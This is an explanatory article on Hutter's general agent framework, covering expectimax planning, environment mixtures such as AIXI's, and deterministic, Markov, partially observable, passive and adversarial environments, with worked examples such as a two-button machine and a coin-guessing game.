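# Deterministic, Markov and adversarial environments in the general agent framework, and the reward an agent can be guaranteed

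## What is the general agent framework?

The general agent framework is a mathematical model of anything that acts, perceives the result and tries to collect reward over time. It belongs to sequential decision theory, the study of series of choices in which earlier choices affect later ones. The framework assumes very little about the world, since an environment can be any rule that gives the probability of what the agent perceives next, given everything that has happened so far. A maze, a card game and a noisy factory process all fit this definition, and a chess opponent can too, if modelled carefully.

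The framework in this form goes back to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, whose *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) covers two cases. In the first, the agent knows its environment. Hutter claimed "nothing remarkable or new" for this case and traced the central calculation back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book on games. The new part was AIXI, an agent that does not know its environment and considers every computable one, giving simpler ones more weight. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), which appeared in a 2007 collection, is a gentler account, and his *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) is the full treatment. Hutter writes y for actions and x for percepts in these works. Later authors, including Leike in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), write a and e.

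### The cycle of action and percept

Time runs in cycles t = 1, 2, …, m, where m is the agent's lifetime. In cycle t the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment then returns a percept e_t = (o_t, r_t), made up of an observation o_t and a numerical reward r_t. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions move motors and send data, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. Rewards can be very sparse. A chess player might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 in all other cycles.

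The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite, and rewards usually lie between 0 and 1. This limit on rewards matters little because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to each, leaves the best policies unchanged.

The history before cycle t is the full record h_t = a_1 e_1 … a_(t−1) e_(t−1). A policy π gives the probability π(a_t | h_t) of each next action after every history. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e_t | h_t a_t) of each next percept after every history and action. Neither definition uses a "state" of the world, and both probabilities may depend on everything back to the first cycle.

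Take a machine with two buttons and a lamp, and a lifetime of m = 2. In cycle 1 the left button pays 0.4 for certain and leaves the lamp dark. The right button pays nothing and turns the lamp green or red, each with probability 1/2. In cycle 2 either button pays 1 or 0, with a chance that depends on the lamp:

| Lamp after cycle 1 | Chance that left pays 1 | Chance that right pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
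| dark | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| green | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| red | 0.1 | 0.6 |

That is a complete environment.

The framework does impose a time order. An environment must be chronological, meaning that its percepts depend on past and present actions and never on future ones. Write ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_m) for the probability of the first t percepts when the agent's actions over its whole lifetime are a_1…a_m. The condition is then

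ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_m) = ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a′_1…a′_m) whenever a_1…a_t = a′_1…a′_t.

Two action sequences that agree up to cycle t must give the same probabilities for e_1…e_t, even if they differ afterwards. On the machine, the chance of a green lamp after pressing right is 1/2 whatever the agent presses next. We can therefore omit the later actions and write ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t). The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which the environment assigns no probability. Hutter pictures the agent and environment as two idealised computers joined by a pair of tapes. Each computer reads what the other has written, and the reading head on each tape always stays behind the writing head.

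The framework also assumes that the agent affects the environment only through its actions, and that the environment affects the agent only through percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model and notes that it is accurate for a program playing chess or Go, but often false for a real-world agent, which is part of the world it acts on.

Together, a policy and an environment fix the probability of every history. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write it as an alternating product and then sort the factors:

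P(a_1 e_1 … a_t e_t) = π(a_1) · ν(e_1 | a_1) · … · π(a_t | h_t) · ν(e_t | h_t a_t)

= [π(a_1) · … · π(a_t | h_t)] × [ν(e_1 | a_1) · … · ν(e_t | h_t a_t)].

The second bracket is ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t). Suppose the agent presses right with probability 1/2 in cycle 1 and always presses left after green. The history "right, green lamp, left, reward 1" then has probability (0.5 × 1) × (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2. A different policy would change only the first bracket. When an agent compares two candidate environments against the same history, the first bracket cancels, so the evidence about the world does not depend on why the agent chose its actions.

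The value V(π, ν) of a policy π in an environment ν is its expected total reward, which is the sum, over all possible histories of m cycles, of each history's probability times its total reward r_1 + … + r_m. Some authors divide by m to get an average. Others, including Kim and Lee, discount later rewards by a constant factor per cycle, which keeps the sum finite when the lifetime is infinite.

### The best policy when the environment is known

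If the agent knows ν, finding the best policy is a matter of working backwards. In the last cycle no future remains, so the agent takes whichever action has the higher expected reward. That fixes what each history is worth on arrival at cycle m. In cycle m − 1 the agent can add this worth to the immediate reward, average over the possible percepts, and again take the best action. Let V_best(h_t) be the highest expected reward still obtainable after history h_t. Then

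V_best(h_t) = max over a_t of Σ over e_t of ν(e_t | h_t a_t) · [r_t + V_best(h_t a_t e_t)],

with V_best = 0 once cycle m is over. The name for this procedure is expectimax, because it alternates expectations with maxima: maximise over a_1, average over e_1, maximise over a_2, and so on down to e_m.

On the two-button machine, start with cycle 2. After a dark lamp the better button is left, worth 0.2. After green it is left again, worth 0.8, and after red it is right, worth 0.6. Now step back to cycle 1:

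- Pressing left is worth 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.
- Pressing right is worth 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

The best policy presses right first, which gives up the certain 0.4, and then follows the lamp. An agent that looked only at the next reward would press left and end with at most 0.6. Hutter makes the same point with chess, where an agent that maximises only its next reward plays very badly, even if the reward is a count of the pieces on the board.

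Maximising and averaging must alternate in the order of time. If the agent had to commit to both presses in advance, all the maximising would be done before any of the averaging. Right followed by left would then be worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, as would right followed by right. The best fixed plan would be to press left twice, which is worth 0.6. That is 0.1 less than the agent can expect if it sees the lamp before choosing its second press.

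None of this involves learning. Ryabko and Hutter (2008) point out in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* that when μ is known, finding the optimal agent is a purely computational problem. The computation can be infeasible in practice. With two actions and four possible percepts, the tree has eight branches per cycle and more than a billion leaves after ten cycles.

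### Two readings of a probability

By convention, μ is the true environment and ν is any environment. In 2000, Hutter distinguished two ways to interpret the probabilities in μ. The machine may contain something like a coin, so that the world itself is random. Or the factory may have settled everything beforehand, and the probability of 1/2 reflects only the agent's uncertainty about which machine it has.

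For planning, the two come to the same thing. Imagine a drawer of 32 machines with no chance in them. Each one fixes the colour that the right button will produce (two options) and whether each of the four possible second presses will pay (sixteen combinations). Attach a probability μ(q) to each such deterministic environment q. The chance of a run of percepts is then the total weight of the machines that would produce it:

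μ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ μ(q), over all q that answer a_1…a_t with e_1…e_t.

The weights can be chosen so that those of the machines that show green after right and then reward left add up to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, as before. Hutter gives the general theorem that an agent planning over weighted deterministic environments takes the same actions as one planning with the step-by-step probabilities. In a later footnote in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter invites readers who reject objective probabilities to assume that μ is deterministic.

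The readings lead to different interpretations of the value 0.7. If the chance is in the machine, an agent that plays many fresh rounds will average close to 0.7. If the probabilities describe the agent's ignorance, 0.7 is a forecast, and no better than the beliefs it is based on. The notation does not settle which reading is meant. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses ν both for a possible true environment and for the agent's own belief distribution.

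### One environment, a class, and a mixture

Using one symbol in these two ways makes it easy to confuse a single known environment, a class of possible environments, and a mixture over that class.

Suppose a second machine exists in which the green and red rows of the table have changed places. Call the original ν_1 and the swapped one ν_2. An agent that knows which it faces can get 0.7 from either. An agent that knows only that it faces one of the two has an environment class, M = {ν_1, ν_2}. A class is a bare set. It carries no probabilities, and a policy has no single value in it, only one value per member:

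| Policy | Value in ν_1 | Value in ν_2 |
|---|---|---|
| left, then left | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| right, then left on green and right on red | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| right, then right on green and left on red | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The class of environments M does not by itself determine which policy is best. Leike states the general problem as choosing a policy that maximises expected reward in any environment in M, and adds that this statement is deliberately vague, since it leaves open how to weigh reward in one environment against a loss in another.

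A mixture ξ settles the matter by adding weights. Each environment ν in M receives a positive weight w(ν), the weights sum to one, and

ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ over ν in M of w(ν) · ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t).

The weights express prior degrees of belief. The mixture ξ is also a chronological environment, so expectimax applies to it unchanged. With weights of 1/2 each, a coloured lamp no longer helps, because after green or red either button gives a reward with probability 0.45. Pressing right first is worth 0.45 and pressing left first is worth 0.6, so the best policy for ξ is to press left twice.

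Hutter proves two general results that the example illustrates. The value of a fixed policy in ξ is the weighted average of its values in the members. The best value obtainable in ξ is at most the weighted average of the best values in the members. In the example, the best value in ξ is 0.6 and the weighted average is 0.7, because the agent doesn't know which machine is on the table.

The weights in a mixture also change with experience. Suppose the agent presses right, sees green, presses left and receives 1. Once the lamp was green, this outcome had chance 0.8 on ν_1 and 0.1 on ν_2, so the weights move from 1/2 each to 8/9 and 1/9. With a lifetime of two cycles, the agent has no cycles left in which to use this information. If it could play many more rounds on the same machine, later rewards would make up for what it loses by pressing right early.

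But the agent's percepts come from μ, not ξ, so its expected reward is the value of its policy in μ, whatever the policy's value in ξ. This is also true of AIXI, whose class of environments is about as large as anyone has managed to use. The class contains all environments that a program can approximate from below, including some whose probabilities total less than one. AIXI gives each environment ν a weight of roughly 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes these as the most general environments "in some arguable sense". A larger class is more likely to contain μ, but it does not increase the reward available in μ.

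### Worst-case value, maximin policy and regret

Averaging with prior weights is one way to judge a policy over a class. The alternatives look at the environments one by one.

The worst-case value of a policy is the lowest value it obtains across the class. Pressing left twice has a worst-case value of 0.6 in M, while the best policy for ν_1 has a worst-case value of 0.2.

A maximin policy has the highest possible worst-case value. In M, the maximin policy is to choose left twice, because no policy averages more than 0.6 over the two machines, and so none can exceed 0.6 on both.

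Regret is the reward of a specified comparison policy or benchmark minus the reward the agent obtained. Compared with the best policy for the true machine, pressing left twice has an expected regret of 0.1 on both ν_1 and ν_2. The best policy for ν_1 has an expected regret of 0 on ν_1 and 0.5 on ν_2.

An agent can use either criterion without a prior. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as an advantage of minimising the largest regret, along with robustness to unmodelled changes and adversarial noise.

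The definition of an environment does not guarantee that an agent can get any reward in it. A third machine that gives 0 reward whatever the agent presses is still a chronological environment, in which every policy has a value and every policy is optimal. Adding it to M lowers the worst-case value of every policy to 0, so every policy becomes maximin. The largest regret of each policy stays the same, because every policy has zero regret on the new machine.

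## How do deterministic and Markov environments fit the framework?

The definition of an environment allows each percept to depend on everything since the first cycle, but most environments that people study are much more restricted. Deterministic environments, Markov decision processes and the other familiar kinds each add a condition on ν(e_t | h_t a_t). These conditions usually make planning easier and sometimes make learning easier.

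### Deterministic environments

An environment is deterministic if ν(e_t | h_t a_t) is always 0 or 1, so that only one percept can follow each history and action. The distribution can then be replaced by a function q that maps the actions so far to the percepts so far: q(a_1…a_t) = e_1…e_t. Past percepts need not be inputs. The second percept may depend on the first, but a_1 already determines the first, so Hutter writes the second as a function of the actions alone and does the same in every later cycle.

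A deterministic policy and a function q together produce exactly one history, which makes planning simple. Every average in the expectimax formula now has a single term with probability 1. The averages drop out and only the maxima remain:

V_best = max over a_1…a_m of (r_1 + … + r_m).

In a known deterministic environment, the agent can search through the action sequences, pick the best one and carry it out without looking at its percepts, because it could have worked them all out beforehand. Committing to a sequence in advance therefore loses no reward, whereas committing to both presses on the two-button machine lost 0.1. The search is also smaller. Two actions and ten cycles give 2^10 = 1,024 sequences, compared with more than a billion leaves for a tree with four possible percepts per cycle. Hutter remarked that the unrealistic assumption of a known deterministic environment had "trivialized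 everything".

Even so, an agent with an infinite lifetime can end up with no reward in a known deterministic environment. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent that works for s days in a row may then take up to s² days off. Each day off gives a reward of 1, and each working day gives 0. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for the first 10 days and take the other 100 off, for a total reward of 100. Repeatedly working for two days and resting for four would bring in only 72. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work before its first day off. As the lifetime goes to infinity, the agent puts off its holiday forever and gets no reward.

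Determinism also helps with learning because, as Leike points out, a single unexpected percept rules out a deterministic candidate for good. A stochastic candidate only loses weight, as when the second two-button machine went from 1/2 to 1/9.

### Stochastic environments as mixtures of deterministic ones

Any environment ν with a finite lifetime can be written as a weighted collection of deterministic ones, like the drawer of 32 machines. Before cycle 1, we independently draw the next percept from ν(· | h a) for every possible history h and action a. The resulting list of percepts is a deterministic environment, and its weight is the probability of drawing that list.

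For any actions a_1…a_t and percepts e_1…e_t, a list gives those percepts in response to those actions exactly when t particular draws produce the matching percepts. The probability of this is ν(e_1 | a_1) · … · ν(e_t | h_t a_t), which equals ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t). Adding up the weights of all such lists therefore recovers the original environment.

The smallest interesting case has one cycle and two actions. Action 0 pays 1 with probability 0.7 and action 1 pays 1 with probability 0.4; otherwise they pay 0. There are four deterministic functions:

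| Reward after action 0 | Reward after action 1 | Weight from independent draws | Another set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.3 |

Both sets of weights give the same environment. In the last column, action 0 yields a reward with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and action 1 with probability 0.4 + 0 = 0.4, as required. The first function can have any weight w from 0.1 to 0.4 if the other three have weights 0.7 − w, 0.4 − w and w − 0.1.

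Different weights can give the same ν because the agent takes only one action and never finds out what reward the other would have given. Suppose action 0 has just given a reward. The chance that action 1 would have given one too is 0.4 under the independent weights and about 0.57 under the others, and ν is consistent with both. This doesn't affect planning, since the value of a policy depends only on ν, but it does affect a benchmark based on choosing with hindsight. An agent that could see the function before acting would get an average reward of 0.82 under the first set of weights and 0.7 under the second.

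Each new percept rules out the functions that disagree with it. The probability of that percept is the total weight of the functions that remain after it, divided by the total weight of those that remained before it. On the two-button machine, the probability of winning by pressing left after green is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

AIXI's mixture also has this form. Leike gives an equivalent definition in which ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) is the sum of 2^(−length of p) over the programs p that output e_1…e_t when fed a_1…a_t. Each such program is deterministic, so we can describe AIXI either as considering random worlds or as considering only deterministic worlds and being unsure which one it is in.

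### Markov environments and the Bellman equation

In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the last observation and the current action settle the probabilities of the next percept. Leike states the condition as

ν(e_t | h_t a_t) = ν(e_t | o_(t−1) a_t) for every history h_t.

The observation is then usually called the state. In Hutter's slightly looser version, the next percept can also depend on the last reward, and the rule can change from cycle to cycle. If the rule stays the same, the environment is stationary.

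The two-button machine is Markov only if the rule may change with the cycle, or if we add a separate starting state. This is because its lamp is dark before cycle 1 and may be dark again before cycle 2, but pressing left has different results in the two cases. In cycle 1 it gives a reward of 0.4 for certain, and in cycle 2, after a dark lamp, it gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2.

The simplest MDPs have a single state. An example is the multi-armed bandit, where there is nothing to observe and each reward depends only on the action just taken. The one-cycle environment above becomes a two-armed bandit if the agent can play it repeatedly.

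The Markov condition collapses the expectimax tree. In the last cycle, the chances depend only on the current state and the action, so the best obtainable reward depends only on the state. The same then holds one cycle earlier, and so on back to the start. All histories that end in the same state with the same number of cycles left therefore have the same best value. Let V_n(s) be that value for state s with n cycles left. Then

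V_n(s) = max over a of Σ over s′, r of ν(s′, r | s, a) · [r + V_(n−1)(s′)], with V_0 = 0.

This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In the earlier tree with a billion leaves, suppose the four percepts combine two observations with two rewards. If the environment is Markov, a table of at most 20 values can replace the tree, with one value for each of two states in each of ten cycles. The best policy also becomes simpler because it depends only on the current state and the number of cycles left.

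With an infinite lifetime, a stationary environment and a constant discount factor γ per cycle, the future looks the same however many cycles have passed. The count n then disappears, and the same function V stands on both sides:

V(s) = max over a of Σ over s′, r of ν(s′, r | s, a) · [r + γ V(s′)].

Take a machine that runs forever and whose lamp is either dark or lit. When the lamp is dark, left pays 0.2 and leaves it dark, while right pays nothing and lights it with probability 1/2. When the lamp is lit, left pays 1 and puts it out, while right pays nothing and leaves it lit. With γ = 0.9, the equations are

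V(dark) = max{0.2 + 0.9 V(dark), 0.9 [½ V(lit) + ½ V(dark)]}

V(lit) = max{1 + 0.9 V(dark), 0.9 V(lit)}.

Solving two equations, rather than evaluating an infinite tree, gives V(dark) ≈ 3.10 and V(lit) ≈ 3.79. The best policy presses right until the lamp comes on and then presses left. Always pressing left from a dark lamp would be worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. For an agent with γ below 1/2, always pressing left is better, because the reward for a lit lamp comes too late.

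Some environments nearly satisfy the Markov condition. In an l-th order Markov environment, the next percept depends only on the last l cycles. Treating those l cycles as one state restores the condition but greatly increases the number of states. Leike's example is the Atari 2600, an old video game console. Most of its games are deterministic MDPs if the last four frames count as one observation. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. The console's 128 bytes of memory allow up to 256^128 states, although a game can reach only a small fraction of them.

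### Hidden states

Sometimes the environment has a Markov state that the agent cannot see. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, has a set of hidden states, a starting state s_0, a rule ν′ for moving between states and a rule ν″ for what the agent perceives in each. To get the probability of a run of percepts, we add up all the hidden paths that could have produced it:

ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ over s_1…s_t of ν′(s_1 | s_0, a_1) · ν″(e_1 | s_1) · … · ν′(s_t | s_(t−1), a_t) · ν″(e_t | s_t).

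Suppose the lamp on the two-button machine turns green or red, each with probability 1/2, and then keeps its colour for many presses, but someone covers it so the agent can't see it. The hidden state is the colour together with the button just pressed. Left wins with probability 0.8 on green and 0.1 on red. An agent presses left twice, winning and then losing. Green now has probability 0.64, and a third press of left will win with probability 0.55. If the agent had lost both times, that probability would be 0.13. The last percept is a loss in both cases, so the agent needs to remember more than that. It doesn't need the full record, because the current probability of each hidden state is a sufficient summary, but that probability can take far more values than the lamp has colours.

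Uncertainty about the environment can also be treated as a hidden state. If an agent gives weight 1/2 to each of the two-button machines ν_1 and ν_2, the hidden state is the identity of the machine, which never changes. A mixture of Markov environments therefore need not be Markov.

An environment that contains another learning agent will usually break the Markov condition, because that agent's actions depend on more than its last action and percept. Leike concludes that the MDP framework requires the agent to be more powerful than its environment.

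### The whole history as the state

Taking the whole history h_t as the state makes every environment formally Markov. The next state is h_t a_t e_t, and its probability depends only on the present state and action, because the present state already contains everything that has happened. Hutter uses this choice of state to connect expectimax with the Bellman equation, without assuming that the environment is stationary or that the agent can observe all of it. Leike likewise treats any environment as a POMDP whose states are histories, allowing infinitely many states.

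Treating each history as a state doesn't make planning easier. The Bellman equation over histories is the expectimax formula, with a separate value for every node of the tree. An agent that knows the environment can still plan correctly, but it can no longer reduce computation by using one value for all the histories that lead to the same state.

Using the whole history as the state causes more trouble for learning. As Hutter notes, the history grows with every cycle, so no state can occur twice in the agent's lifetime. Algorithms for MDPs typically rely on visiting each state many times. For example, an agent can estimate how often pressing left brings a reward when the lamp is green by trying it many times. If the state is the whole history, the agent gets at most one try per state.

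Theoretical guarantees become empty for the same reason. Leike cites a bound on regret for ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. The bound grows in proportion to the number of states and to the number of steps needed to travel between them. When histories are the states, the number of states is enormous and the number of steps is infinite, because no action leads back to a shorter history.

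To learn anything, an agent has to treat some different histories as alike, and the formal trick doesn't specify which ones. Hutter saw no obvious universal measure of similarity. The agent Hutter imagined would see video images and live for about 2^32 cycles, with 2^65536 possible pairs of action and percept, so even a single percept would usually occur only once. Hutter later proposed learning how to group histories into states. Leike judged in 2016 that the search for a good criterion for grouping them had so far failed. However, Hutter had proved strong bounds relating the best value in a grouped process to the best value in the original, even when the original is not Markov.

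### Passive environments

In a passive environment, the agent's actions affect its own rewards and nothing else. Predicting a sequence is the standard case. Let z_1 z_2 … be a sequence of bits with known probabilities P(z_1…z_t). The action a_t is a guess at z_t, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Hutter leaves out the observation because the guess and the reward already reveal the bit: z_t is a_t after a reward of 1, and 1 − a_t after a reward of 0. With the bits worked out in this way, the environment is

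ν(r_1…r_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = P(z_1…z_t).

If an agent knows P, its best policy is greedy. Whatever its lifetime, it should always guess the likelier next bit given the bits so far, because a guess changes neither the later bits nor what the agent learns about them. The value of this policy is m minus the expected number of errors. On the two-button machine, being greedy lowered the value by 0.1 because the first press affected which lamp the agent would see.

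If the sequence had three symbols and the agent still saw only its reward, a wrong guess would leave two possibilities open, so an unlikely guess might be worth making for the information. Information can matter in the same way in function minimisation, where an agent tries inputs to find a low value. The function never changes, but the agent's choice of inputs determines which values it sees. Hutter therefore classed the problem as active in 2000, along with game playing, and found that a greedy agent fails at it.

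A passive environment need not be Markov. The binary digits of π form a deterministic sequence, but no fixed rule can produce each digit from only the last l digits. Such a rule would eventually produce a repeating pattern, and the digits of π never settle into one.

Ryabko and Hutter call prediction "comparably easy" even in arbitrary unknown environments. A greedy agent using AIXI's mixture makes only finitely many errors on any computable deterministic sequence.

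### Independent episodes

Many tasks start afresh from time to time, as when an agent plays one game after another. If the episodes are independent, the distribution is a product with one factor per episode:

ν(all percepts ‖ all actions) = ν_1(percepts in episode 1 ‖ actions in episode 1) · ν_2(percepts in episode 2 ‖ actions in episode 2) · …

Hutter calls an environment factorizable if it splits into independent episodes. The best action then depends only on what has happened in the current episode, and the agent need not plan beyond its end. Any planning horizon at least as long as the longest episode gives the same actions, so the agent cannot endlessly postpone its holiday. An agent that plays 50 independent rounds on a known two-button machine, with an expected reward of 0.7 per round, can expect 50 × 0.7 = 35 in total by solving the same two-cycle problem each time.

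If an agent does not know which environment it faces, the rounds are not independent under its mixture, even though they are independent on each machine. Suppose the agent faces either ν_1 or ν_2, gives each a weight of 1/2, and plays every round on the same machine. If it wins the first round by pressing left on green, the weights move to 8/9 and 1/9 as before, and the value of pressing right first in the next round rises from 0.45 to 0.64.

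Mixing environments does not preserve determinism or the Markov condition. It does preserve passivity if every environment in the class is passive, because a weighted average of distributions over sequences is another distribution over sequences. AIXI's class contains many environments that are not passive, so Hutter notes that the equation for sequence prediction fails for AIXI's mixture, though he expects it to hold approximately in the long run.

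| Environment | Condition on the distribution | What the condition makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Every percept has probability 0 or 1 | Planning is a search over action sequences, and one wrong percept refutes a candidate |
| Bandit | The next reward depends only on the current action | There is only one state to learn about |
| Markov (MDP) | The next percept depends only on the last observation and the current action | One value per state and cycle replaces the tree, and states can recur |
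| l-th order Markov | The next percept depends only on the last l cycles and the current action | The same, with more states |
| Partially observable (POMDP) | The percepts come from a hidden Markov state | The probabilities of the hidden states can stand in for the history |
| Whole history as state | None | Nothing |
| Passive | The actions affect only the agent's own rewards | The greedy action is the best one if the agent sees or can infer each symbol |
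| Independent episodes | The distribution is a product of one factor per episode | The agent can plan one episode at a time |

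## In what sense is an opponent just another environment?

A chess player learns about the opponent's intentions only from the opponent's moves. The general agent framework leaves out intentions and represents the opponent only by the probability of each reply after each history. An opponent with a fixed way of playing is therefore an environment whose observations are the opponent's replies.

### Hutter's construction for games like chess

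Hutter worked this out in 2000 for strictly competitive games without dice, in which the players take turns and one side's gain is the other's loss. In round t the agent makes move a_t and the opponent answers with o_t. After n rounds, a function C(a_1 o_1 … a_n o_n) gives the result, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The agent wants C to be high and the opponent wants it to be low. Dummy moves pad out a game that ends early, and an illegal move can count as an immediate loss.

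Let W(h) be the result that follows from history h if both sides play perfectly from there on. After the last round, W is simply C. Before that,

W(h) = max over a of min over o of W(h a o).

Players who always choose the moves that attain these maxima and minima are playing minimax. A minimax opponent answers a_t with whichever reply o makes W(h_t a_t o) smallest, and settles ties by some fixed rule. Written as an environment, this opponent is

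ν(o_t | h_t a_t) = 1 if o_t is that reply, and 0 otherwise.

The reward is 0 in cycles 1 to n − 1 and C in cycle n. Hutter describes this environment as both a perfect player and a teacher, though "a very crude one", because the agent learns only at the end whether it has won.

So far, only the opponent plays minimax. The agent runs expectimax, which averages over replies and contains no minimum. To see what it does, work backwards. In the last round,

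V_best(h_n) = max over a of Σ over o of ν(o | h_n a) · C(h_n a o).

Only one reply has a positive probability, and it is the reply that makes C smallest. The average is therefore equal to the minimum, and V_best(h_n) = W(h_n). Now suppose that V_best and W agree on every history one round later. No reward arrives in round t, so

V_best(h_t) = max over a of Σ over o of ν(o | h_t a) · W(h_t a o) = max over a of min over o of W(h_t a o) = W(h_t).

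Again, the only term left in the sum is the smallest. The two functions therefore agree at every step back to the first move, and the agent's best actions are exactly the minimax moves.

### The same agent against other opponents

The proof relies on how the opponent would reply to every move the agent might consider, including moves the agent never makes. A one-round game shows why. After action A, the opponent can choose a result of 4 or 0 for the agent, and after action B, a result of 2 or 1.

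| How the opponent replies | Value of A | Value of B | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the lower result | 0 | 1 | B |
| Chooses at random, with equal chances | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| Chooses the lower result after B and the higher one after A | 4 | 1 | A |
| Chooses the lower result with probability p | 4(1 − p) | 2 − p | A if p is below 2/3 |

The opponent in the third row looks perfect when the agent plays B, because it makes the best available reply. The agent should still play A, because the opponent blunders after A. If it blundered there only one time in five, A would be worth 0.8 and B would be the better move.

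The agent follows the same rule in all four rows. The distribution captures any hostility, and expectimax itself is neither pessimistic nor optimistic. An agent with the wrong distribution can lose reward by overestimating or underestimating the opponent's hostility. It gets 1.5 instead of 2 if it prepares for a minimising opponent and meets a random one, and 0 instead of 1 if it expects a random opponent and meets a minimising one. Hutter notes that minimax is optimal only if both players are rational, and that an agent able to detect an opponent's errors could do better by departing from it.

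Against a perfect opponent, playing minimax in each game is the best way to play a series if all the games have the same length, because each game is then an independent episode. It may not be the best way if the players have a fixed total number of moves and start a new game whenever one ends. Hutter points out that the better player should then keep games short, to fit in more wins, and the weaker player should drag them out. The better player might even prefer a quick draw to a long win. If new games bring that player one win per 30 moves on average, using 60 more moves to win the current game means giving up an average of two wins in new games.

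### What the opponent knows

How much harm an opponent can do depends on what it knows when it chooses. Computer scientists classify adversaries this way when they study online algorithms, which must respond to each request before seeing the next. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes an oblivious adversary, which chooses all its requests in advance, from adaptive adversaries, which choose each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers.

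A guessing game lets us compare these with two further cases. In each round, an opponent places a coin b_t showing heads or tails, the agent guesses a_t, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. The agent then sees the coin. Suppose the opponent wants the agent to lose and knows the rule the agent uses to guess. The last column gives the expected reward per round for an agent that guesses by tossing its own fair coin.

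| Opponent | Probability of the coin b_t | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the list of coins in advance | Does not depend on any guess | 1/2 |
| Sees past guesses | Can depend on h_t but not on a_t | 1/2 |
| Hears the present guess before placing the coin | Can depend on h_t and a_t | 0 |
| Reads the agent's policy afresh, whatever it is | Can depend on h_t and on π itself | 1/2 |

A deterministic agent would get nothing in any row, because an opponent who knows its rule can predict every guess. Ben-David and colleagues make the same observation about deterministic algorithms, against which an adaptive adversary is no stronger than an oblivious one.

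When a program makes random choices, an adversary can gain a great deal by seeing the past ones. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) gives an example with two memory pages and a cache that holds one of them. In each round the adversary requests a page. If the page is not in the cache, the program counts a miss and chooses at random which page to keep. An adversary who sees that choice can always request the other page, forcing a miss in every round. If the adversary must fix n requests in advance, the probability of n misses is only 1/2^n.

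A list of coins written in advance is a passive environment, like the sequences in the previous section. An opponent who sees past guesses makes the environment active. An opponent who also hears the present guess is like a chess player, who sees each move before answering it. All three are ordinary chronological environments. In Hutter's basic cycle, the environment replies after the agent acts, so the framework allows for an opponent who sees the present action. Less informed opponents are special cases.

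An opponent that reacts during play is equivalent to one that prepares all its reactions beforehand. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) therefore defines every adversary as a sequence of functions fixed before the first round. The function f_t takes the actions x_1, …, x_t and returns the agent's loss in round t. For an oblivious adversary, f_t depends only on x_t. For an adversary with memory m, it depends on x_t and the m actions before it. A penalty for switching actions requires only m = 1. With no limit on memory, the adversary is fully adaptive.

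In this notation, seeing the present action gives the adversary no extra power, because f_t can already assign a high loss to every action. In the guessing game it does, because the rules require one of the two guesses to be right. An opponent who places the coin first has to leave the agent a winning guess, even if the agent can't tell which it is.

### Simultaneous moves

The framework can represent games with simultaneous moves, like rock–paper–scissors, even though each cycle has an action followed by a percept. Moves are simultaneous in a game if neither player knows the other's move when choosing, even if one player moves earlier.

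Suppose both players see everything that has happened so far. Let π_2(b | h_t) be the probability that the opponent chooses b, and let σ(e_t | h_t, a_t, b) be the probability, under the rules of the game, of the agent's percept once both have moved. The agent's environment is then

ν(e_t | h_t a_t) = Σ over b of π_2(b | h_t) · σ(e_t | h_t, a_t, b).

The agent's action a_t appears in the rules but not in the opponent's choice.

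The game with actions A and B can also have simultaneous moves, where the opponent chooses left or right without seeing the agent's action. Left gives the agent 0 for A and 2 for B, while right gives 4 for A and 1 for B. If the opponent goes left with probability q, the agent's expected reward is 4(1 − q) for A and 1 + q for B. An agent that knows q can get the larger of the two, which is smallest at q = 0.6, where both are 1.6. An opponent who sees the action first can hold the agent to 1, which is 0.6 less.

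Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, treat the general case, with any number of players who may each see something different. They combine the game with the other players' strategies to form one player's "subjective environment". The other players can be incompetent, colluding or cooperative. Since the player doesn't know what the others have seen, this environment averages over the possibilities, giving more weight to those that fit the player's own record.

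The average does not depend on the player's own policy, even though the others have been reacting to it. The player's own factors π(a_t | h_t) depend only on its own record, so they are the same for all full histories that agree with that record, and they cancel as they did when a single agent compared two environments.

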